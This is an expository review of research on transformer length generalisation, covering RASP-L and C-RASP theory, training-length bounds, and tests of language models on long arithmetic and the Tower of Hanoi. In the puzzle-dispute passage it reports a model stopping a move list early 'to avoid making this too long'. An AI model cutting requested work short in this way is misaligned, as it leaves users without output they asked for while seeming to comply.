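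Copying should extend to longer inputs only if no symbol repeats. To copy "c a d b", a model can find the last letter it wrote in the original and write the letter that follows it there. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. In "a b a a b", however, different letters follow "a" in different places, so the model has to keep track of its exact position in the string. Models failed to copy strings with repeated symbols when these were longer than those in training.

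Parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, is hard for transformers to extend to longer inputs. The natural method reads one symbol at a time and reverses its answer at every 1, which requires a loop. Another method adds up all the 1s at once and checks whether the total is odd, but longer strings can have larger totals than any in training. Models did no better than guessing on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

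A scratchpad provides the missing loop. With a scratchpad and index hints, every model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols solved parity on strings of 50. Repeating the layers also provides a loop. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) expresses parity, addition and copying each as a RASP-L step repeated once per unit of length. Looped transformers trained to adjust the number of repetitions to the problem handled longer inputs on these tasks than the alternatives tested.

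Scratchpads don't always help. A short RASP-L program can find the most frequent symbol in a string without written steps. When Zhou and colleagues added a natural-looking scratchpad that required a more complicated program, accuracy on longer strings fell. The conjecture had predicted this drop, which would be unexpected if written steps were generally helpful.

The conjecture also explains why addition is hard and why digit order matters. Finding the two digits that belong in a column requires arithmetic on positions, so plain addition has no known RASP-L program. Index hints remove this obstacle, and the program is short if the model also writes the answer backwards. A program for the normal order also exists, but it is much longer because it has to look ahead for carries. The conjecture predicts that the normal order is harder but possible. Models that used the normal order did extend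 to long carries once the training data included enough of them.

Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Finding the shortest program that fits a given training set is also hard, so researchers can't check the third condition in advance. A proof required a more precisely defined language.

### The theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP, a language built on counting. At each place in a string, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol, count the places so far that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. For example, it can check whether brackets are balanced:

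1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Count the places so far at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones.
4. At the end, accept the string if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero.

The same four lines work at every length. Parity has no such program, because C-RASP can compare a count with another number but can't divide it by two. It can only check for an even count up to some limit, by listing the even numbers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the size of the expression affects training. An expression that checks for an even count of up to 2*k* has size *k* + 1, so doubling the limit roughly doubles the expression's size. Checking whether a count exceeds *k* takes an expression that grows only with the number of digits in *k*. Models extended this second task to longer inputs almost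 perfectly, while tasks that need large expressions required impractically large training sets.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues describes an idealised learner:

1. The learner sees the correct output for every input up to length *n*/2.
2. It considers every transformer with room for *n* tokens that gets all of these inputs right.
3. It chooses the simplest of these, or very nearly the simplest. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly distant tokens attend to each other because of their positions alone.

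If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every large enough *n* the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*. The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many algorithms below a given level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so training inputs that are long enough rule out every wrong one.

The theorem covers transformers with no positional encoding and those with a separate learned vector for each position. With learned vectors, the calculation must work the same way wherever the problem starts in the sequence. Programs may then also use local positional information, such as which symbol came just before, and periodic information, such as whether a position is odd or even. The theorem does not cover rotary encoding or position coupling.

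Unlike the idealised learner, ordinary training uses only a sample of the short inputs, may not fit them perfectly, and doesn't search for the simplest solution. Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights tend to keep position-based attention between distant tokens small, which would give ordinary training a similar preference for simple solutions, but they leave a proof to later work.

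They also proved that addition lies outside the theorem's guarantee. Suppose one person holds the first number and another holds the second. If a transformer of the kind the theorem covers could add the numbers, the first person could send the second everything needed for the answer in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. But the second person needs every digit of the first number, so for long enough numbers the message is too short. The same argument rules out copying strings with repeated symbols.

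Models can still sometimes add numbers longer than those in training. In a 2021 study by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues, models of all sizes trained on 15-digit sums couldn't add 20-digit numbers, but models trained on 30 digits could add numbers of up to 60 digits. Huang and colleagues allow for such cases, since they expect a model to fail on tasks outside the guarantee only once the test inputs are sufficiently longer than the training inputs.

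They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The results matched the theory on eight tasks such as copying and sorting, and on 17 *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages, and the models handled longer inputs in all 13. They proved that no such program exists for the other four, and the models failed on longer inputs in those.

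*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes how researchers use such results to predict other failures. If a model that could do a new task could also do parity, the new task must lie outside C-RASP too. C-RASP still assumes a fixed set of symbols, whereas index hints need a new label for every extra column. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, that removes this restriction and keeps the guarantee.

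### An algebraic test for regular languages

Huang and colleagues had to find a program or a proof for each language separately. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a procedure that decides whether any given regular language is in C-RASP. The procedure starts from a table, called the syntactic monoid, of all the effects that strings can have on the machine's state. It searches for a counter that accounts for part of the table, removes that part, and repeats. The language is in C-RASP exactly when these steps account for the whole table. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table.

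A language is always outside C-RASP if it involves a cycle, such as the alternation between odd and even in parity, or a *flip-flop*, a memory that some symbols overwrite and others leave unchanged. The carry in addition is a flip-flop, because a column that sums to 9 leaves it unchanged and any other column overwrites it. The remainder in division by 6 takes only six values, but it involves a cycle because it depends partly on the sum of the digits so far modulo 3. A fixed number of states is therefore not enough for a transformer to extend a task to longer inputs. How the states change also matters, unless the model writes them down as it goes.

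The algebraic test can separate languages that look almost the same. Joining copies of "ab" and "bbaa" in any order gives a language in C-RASP, but joining copies of "ab" and "aabb" does not. Depth, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, helps to explain the difference. In the first language, every descent to depth −1 leads to exactly one visit to depth −2, so a program can detect an error by comparing two counts. In the second language, an "ab" block rises to depth 1 without reaching depth 2, and this can hide a later error. For example, the invalid string "abaababb" has the same number of a's and b's at each depth as the valid string "aabbaabb". The test establishes that more complicated counting programs can't recognise the second language either.

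Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the predictions on 125 regular languages. They trained small GPT-2-style models (GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model) without positional encoding. During training, each model received strings of up to 50 symbols and output the machine's state after each symbol. In tests on strings of up to 500 symbols, models stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP, while accuracy on the other languages typically collapsed soon after 50 symbols. Ten times as much training data did not change this pattern. The paper reports a clear separation between the two groups but does not give the percentage of languages for which the predictions were correct.

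The researchers' method of choosing models makes the successes look more typical than they are. For each language, they tried many model sizes and learning rates and kept the combination that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts until five models got every short test string right, and their main results show the best of the five. Averages over the five show the same separation between languages inside and outside C-RASP. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing because they happened despite this search. For languages in C-RASP, the results show that training can find a solution that extends to inputs ten times as long, but not how often it does.

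Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025, when they found that transformers failed on some languages that are in C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that this study included only three such languages. It also trained models to classify whole strings as valid or invalid, which gives them less guidance than training them to report the state after every symbol. Whether the prediction holds may therefore depend on how much of the procedure the training examples reveal.

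### How long must the training examples be?

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length exists but gives no way to find it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives bounds for transformers with one or two layers. The two-layer bound is exponential and can be computed, but it applies only to models whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly. C-RASP programs appear to need such jumps when they compare counts.

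Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked for a general rule. Suppose a learner knows that the correct C-RASP program has at most a certain size. Can an algorithm calculate a length *N* such that seeing the right answer for every string up to *N* is enough to identify the program's behaviour at all lengths? They proved that no algorithm can, even for programs with only two levels of counting:

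1. For any equation in whole numbers, such as *x*² + *y*² = *z*², one can write a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that spell out a solution.
2. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, just like a program that always answers no.
3. If an algorithm could calculate *N*, one could run the first program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, the equation would have no solution.
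4. This would give a method for deciding whether any such equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists, which is the negative answer to a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900.

The result concerns the hardest programs of each size, so a particular task may still need only short examples. In 2025, Thomas Chen and colleagues had already found computable bounds for programs with one level of counting.

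A computable bound also exists for transformers that store every number, including those inside attention, with a fixed number of bits. These models can count only up to a limit. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that training strings of length exponential in the model's size are enough, and that some tasks require strings that long. For instance, a program that accepts only a string of exactly one million a's needs just 20 binary digits to write that number. Until a learner is trained on that string, it can't distinguish this program from one that rejects everything.

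Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also studied the fixed-precision case and asked how many examples a model needs as well as how long they must be. They compared the learned model with the true one as both read a string. In such models, the comparison moves through a chain of states and never returns to one it has left, so two models that agree on every string up to the length of the longest possible chain agree on all strings.

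Random strings have to be longer than the minimum length, because few strings of that length go through the whole chain. One task was to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about once in 335,000 cases, while a random string of 50 letters contains them all about 60% of the time. A few longer strings can therefore be more informative than a huge number of short ones. Extra length helps little once most strings contain what the model needs to learn the task.

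Henry and colleagues found this pattern on three families of tasks when they trained models in the ordinary way and tested them at five times the training length. They counted only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Their bound can be computed, but its constants are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models. It also doesn't cover tasks that need unlimited counting, such as deciding whether a string has more a's than b's.

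Random sums would probably benefit much less from extra length, because long runs of carries remain rare in them.

### When a solution exists but training misses it

A C-RASP program or a set of hand-chosen weights proves that a solution exists, but training from random initial weights may not find it. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity exactly, but transformers trained by standard methods failed to learn the task.

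Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured how rare such solutions are by calculating the probability that a one-layer transformer, with every weight chosen at random within fixed limits, would be correct on every input of length *n*. They then trained models on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them on strings of 511, where guessing would be right about half the time.

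| Task | How the probability changes with length *n* | Average accuracy at 511 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | Does not shrink towards zero | 100% |
| Decide whether most symbols are 1s | Shrinks like 1/(*n* log *n*) | 83% |
| Report the symbol at a requested place | Shrinks like 1/*n*³ | 60% |
| Parity | Zero for all but short strings | not trained |

By these formulas, going from 51 symbols to 511 makes a correct solution about 16 times rarer for the majority task and about 1,000 times rarer for the requested-place task. Parity is impossible for these small models because the answer has to change with each additional 1, and a single layer of fixed size can produce only a limited number of changes.

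In the requested-place task, attention must be strongest at exactly the requested place. Part of the error in the model's attention grows with the square of the place number, so that part is a hundred times larger at place 500 than at place 50. Training on short strings does little to remove an error that has no effect on them. The trained models with smaller errors of this kind did better on long strings.

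Zhu and Chiang then changed the model so that this part of the error could no longer grow with the square of the place number. The probability of a correct solution now shrank only as 1/*n*, and accuracy at 511 rose from 60% to 85%. This is better evidence than a correlation because repairing the fault found in the analysis had the expected effect.

How common correct solutions are doesn't always predict what training finds. Adding a sine-wave positional encoding to the majority model made correct solutions much rarer at long lengths, but accuracy rose slightly, from 83% to 88%. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly at random, and it may favour regions where solutions are more common. The calculations also cover only one-layer models, so they don't show how rare correct solutions are in the deeper transformers used for arithmetic.

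### What the theory implies for the two tests

The theory predicts success on longer inputs from the form of the procedure, not the meaning of the task. Majority and parity both depend on the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, yet transformers extend majority to longer strings and not parity. Copying is easy when no symbol repeats and hard when symbols do, even if the symbols mean nothing. Writing the answer's digits in reverse order changes the prediction for addition, although the numbers and their sum stay the same. A transformer can therefore fail on a length split because the procedure suits it badly, even if the longer problem contains nothing new in meaning.

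The theorem does not cover recombination splits, because its idealised learner sees every short input, so no combination of familiar parts is missing from training. The RASP-L conjecture does apply to these splits, because one of its conditions is that no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

In an experiment resembling a recombination split, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether all 20 symbols in a string were 1s. In training, a 0 could appear only in the first 15 places. In the test, it appeared only in the last five, which put a familiar symbol in a new place without changing the length. The transformer got every test string right. The shortest RASP-L program for the task searches the whole string for a 0, and ignoring the last five places would make it longer. A rival theory, that networks learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits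 the data, wrongly predicts that the model will ignore those places.

The same reasoning does not clearly predict whether a model will correctly add a 7 above an 8 when that pairing is missing from training, because RASP-L allows both a general rule for adding digits and a table that lists the answer for each pair. If the shortest program uses the rule, the model should get the new pairing right. If it uses the table, the training data does not determine the missing entry.

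## How do current language models cope as numbers and calculations grow?

The best language models of 2026 can multiply longer numbers than those of a year or two earlier, but their accuracy still usually falls at some point as digits are added. Outsiders can't tell whether this is strictly a failure of length extrapolation, because they don't know how long the calculations in a commercial model's training data were. A model that fails at 60 digits may have been trained on no 60-digit calculations, or on thousands without learning much from them. Developers can also train a new model on longer calculations, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean better extrapolation.

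A model can answer at once, write out its reasoning first, or pass the calculation to a calculator or a program. These methods test different abilities, but many published scores mix them.

### Addition up to 100 digits

In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length. Each model received 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and was told to write only the answer. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Google's own Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without permission to run code.

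Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. GPT-5 held up fairly well, with roughly 70% accuracy or more at every length. With code, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python program and made far fewer errors. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run a program or copied the result incorrectly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which can work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. Their scores may therefore partly reflect written reasoning, even though the instruction was to write just the answer.

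Two kinds of mistake made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds digits from different columns. For example, an answer to 555,555 + 123,456 that starts with 567900 matches the first digits of 5,555,550 + 123,456, as if the model had shifted the first number one place to the left. In a *close carry error*, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, 10 + 19 is 29, but a model that wrongly carries from the units column starts its answer with a 3. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers.

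Tokenisation seems to contribute to misalignment. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no digits over. Under column addition, 60-digit sums should be no easier than 59-digit ones. However, reading one digit at a time does not solve the problem, since the models that do so made more misalignment errors overall.

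### Multiplication in text, images and sound

Multiplication becomes difficult at much shorter lengths. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They measured the difficulty of each problem by its *arithmetic load*. To calculate the load, they counted the digits in both operands and multiplied that total by the number of digits that aren't zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, while that of 40 × 30 is 4 × 2 = 8, because multiplying by zero takes little work. This rough measure ignores carries, but it predicted accuracy nearly as well as more detailed counts of the steps.

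Accuracy fell as the load rose, in every format. For problems written in ordinary digits, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller of two Qwen models fell to 50% accuracy at a load of 51 to 53, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and the larger Qwen model fell to 50% at 69 to 74. Two *n*-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 4*n*², so the weaker models fell to 50% between three and four digits and the stronger ones just above four.

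When Balter and colleagues tested reading separately, the models read the problems with above 99% accuracy in every format. The format still affected some models' calculations. Grok 4.20's accuracy dropped to 50% at a load of 70 when it received digits as text, but at a load of 51 when it received an image of the numbers written in words.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only at about 360, the load of two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on tests that they finished in minutes. Its advantage may therefore come largely from doing much more written work.

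*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models collapsed at four. All of them failed at 15 digits, although they could still do long additions.

### Newer models

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal online test, suggests rapid progress. Each model does seven multiplications five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

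This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 2025 version of the check had rounded the correct answer to the nine-digit problem. The 35 answers also cover only seven problems, and the digits in several follow a simple order. The nine-digit product may well appear in training text, so a model could have memorised it. Random numbers would make a better test. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 30 answers right, although every problem had a load below the level at which its accuracy began to fall in the study by Balter and colleagues.

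Nobody seems to have published arithmetic accuracy by digit length for the strongest models of late 2026. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a late-2026 model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but this score doesn't show how accurately the model can multiply 50-digit numbers without a tool.

The closest evidence comes from *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for three-dimensional worlds where one event causes the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the latter working in a coding tool, each scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked in a coding tool. These models therefore still have difficulty with longer sequences, at least when each step depends on earlier ones, but the result doesn't show how well they do long arithmetic.

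### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable model will fail on a long enough calculation if it never corrects its mistakes. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of getting *n* steps right is then *pⁿ*. At 99.9% accuracy per step:

- a 50-digit addition has 50 columns and succeeds about 95% of the time
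- two 20-digit numbers need 400 digit products, which all succeed about 67% of the time
- two 50-digit numbers need 2,500 digit products, which all succeed about 8% of the time

The multiplication figures leave out the work of adding the products, so the chance of a correct answer would be lower still.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, *s*:

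*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps correctly. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of short problems, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The assumption of a constant error rate often doesn't fit the data. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the whole input, and that the model writes a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions *q* in which the output can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

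accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the problem. The table below compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 63% accuracy at length 50.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 80% | 98% |
| 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 40% | 22% |
| 200 | 16% | 6% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy is almost perfect at first and then falls quickly. The model uses the same method throughout, but someone who saw only the scores might think it had a method for short problems and none for long ones.

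Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including multiplication, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which all reasoned before answering. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. When Raju and Netrapalli prompted the model to follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted again. They suggest that the model had been switching between methods at different lengths.

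A good fit doesn't prove that the explanation is right, and a version in which the noise grows more slowly fitted about as well. The explanation gets some further support from a test in which Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, with a power of *x* marking each digit's place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Marking each digit's place had also helped transformers trained only on arithmetic.

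### Random slips or no procedure?

Someone who can multiply may still get a 20-digit problem wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a procedure for multiplying. Millière and Buckner warn that a right answer can mislead too, because the model may have seen the problem in training or used a shortcut that happened to work.

The pattern of errors can help show whether a model has a correct procedure but makes random slips, or has no correct procedure. In the first case, repeated attempts should go wrong in different places, and the right answer should usually be the most common one. Features that don't matter to the procedure, such as whether the input's length is a multiple of three, shouldn't affect accuracy. In the second case, the model is more likely to repeat the same mistakes, and taking a majority vote over many attempts won't help.

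Bie and colleagues tested whether models' errors are random slips, using sums with exactly 15 close carries (columns that add up to 9 or 10). If a model gets each of these wrong with the same probability *p*, the chance that it gets exactly *i* right before its first error is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The actual counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The models therefore seem to handle carries by a method that usually works but sometimes fails at random.

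The models' errors are concentrated in columns that total 9 or 10. This suggests that the models estimate whether a column is large enough to produce a carry, and sometimes get the borderline cases wrong. They probably don't add each column exactly, because exact addition would be no more error-prone at 9 and 10 than at other totals.

Some wrong answers in multiplication follow even stranger patterns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 problems, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit ones. The models could write at most ten tokens, so they had to answer almost at once. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the highest columns, most of its wrong digits were off by exactly one. Its wrong answers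 differed from the right ones by 1.1% on average.

Random slips in long multiplication wouldn't produce such a strong preference for odd or even digits. The model seems to combine an estimate of the answer's size with separate information about its digits, much like the narrow heuristics researchers have found inside other models. However, the pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, which were less accurate overall. Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B, at 60.8% against 56.4%, so a stronger pattern doesn't correspond to higher accuracy.

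### The dispute over long puzzles

Puzzles are another way to lengthen a task without making each step much harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

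In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at about eight, and accuracy fell to zero on larger puzzles. As the puzzles neared the size at which models failed completely, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

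Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the apparent collapse came from the design of the tests. One puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution at the larger sizes, yet models received zero for failing to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped before listing every move, and one wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though there were few trials.

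The objection about River Crossing is clearly right. The objections about the Tower of Hanoi are weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before reaching nine. A program for this puzzle is a common textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it. Writing the program shows at most that the model knows the method, while the original test required the model to carry it out.

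Raju and Netrapalli tested this by giving models a simple rule for choosing each move and relabelling the disks so that the models could not repeat a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected from accumulating noise. This helps explain why the solution method hadn't helped in the Apple study. The models could probably apply the method, but not reliably for long enough. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes such failures mainly to execution, and reports that models needed long tasks broken up to remain stable.

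In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate per move can't fully explain this, because the number of disks should then not affect how soon the first mistake comes. The larger arrangement may have been harder for the model to track, or the model may have taken shortcuts because the full answer would be long.

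### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. Almost all the models tested could do the first step nearly perfectly. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

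The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so mistakes carried over from earlier turns can't explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone lowered accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that even blank space can have this effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the proportion of earlier errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since text that already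 contains mistakes is more likely to contain others.

Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were not. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could do more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

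### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a language model for each move and included only the information needed for that move, so the model did not have to work from a long history of its own output.

They also used voting to catch errors. For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is

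*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

At 99% accuracy per vote, a model without voting would have practically no chance of completing the task. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of an error on each move to about one in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake. A lead of four raises this to about 99%. Fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

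This calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If a model made the same mistake every time, voting would select that mistake. The perfect run is therefore good evidence that the models' errors on these moves were mostly random. It doesn't show that a model could organise the task by itself, because the researchers decided what counted as a step and a separate program passed the position of the disks from one call to the next.

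In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) left more of the organisation to the model. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to carry out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. In the main experiment, the tools did the arithmetic exactly, so any errors had to come from the model's bookkeeping.

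On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right (62%). Another 71 runs on the same service never produced one, some of them because the researchers stopped them during development. The result also depended on giving the model its earlier reasoning back at every turn, and the success rate fell sharply without it. Putting exactly the same text in the visible part of the conversation didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 24 steps.

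Some of the errors followed a pattern. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and all seven failed. Pai and Xian also tried replacing the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did the arithmetic by majority vote. This corrected many arithmetic slips, but voting can't restore a call that the first model never made.

### Who gets the credit?

A correct answer to a long calculation may come from the network alone or from a larger system that includes it. The table shows what each component does in both cases.

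| Method | What the network does | What the rest of the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | The whole calculation | Nothing |
| Written reasoning | Chooses and carries out every step | Stores the text |
| Writing a program | Writes out the procedure | Carries it out |
| Using a calculator | Copies the numbers in and the result out | The whole calculation |
| One call per step, with voting | Carries out single steps | Divides the task, passes on results and counts votes |

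Productivity is supposed to be something the learner has acquired, which is one reason to credit only the network. If a calculator's ability to add very long numbers counted as the model's, almost any model that could copy digits into it would be productive, and the test would reveal little about what the model had learned. Bie and colleagues also argue that fixing one weakness at a time, for instance by adding a tool, is unlikely to produce a generally reliable system. A model that misaligns long numbers may have similar trouble in tasks for which no tool exists.

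The main reason to credit the larger system is that we do the same for people. Hardly anyone can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head, but we say people know how to multiply because they can do it on paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same comparison when they argued that a lack of memory, not of knowledge, limits what people can do. If we refused to count a model's written steps, we would hold it to a stricter standard than we hold people.

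The comparison with paper supports giving the network credit for written reasoning, because paper stores the work without supplying the method. It doesn't support giving credit for using a calculator. A pupil who uses one hasn't shown that they can multiply, and teachers often forbid calculators for this reason. Programs are harder to judge, because someone who can write a correct program for multiplication understands the procedure in some sense, unless they have only memorised the program. A researcher could check for memorisation by asking the network for a program that follows an unfamiliar version of the rules.

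The system that solved the 20-disk puzzle worked like an office in which each clerk does one small task and passes the result on. It completed a job that no part of it could have done alone, but much of the credit belongs to whoever divided up the work.

Whether a model deserves credit for its written reasoning also depends on whether it uses that reasoning to reach its answer. In earlier experiments, models sometimes gave the right answer after incorrect steps, so those answers can't have come entirely from the written steps. A researcher can test this by changing one digit in the model's working and letting it continue. If the model is using its working, the final answer should change to match, unless the model corrects the error.
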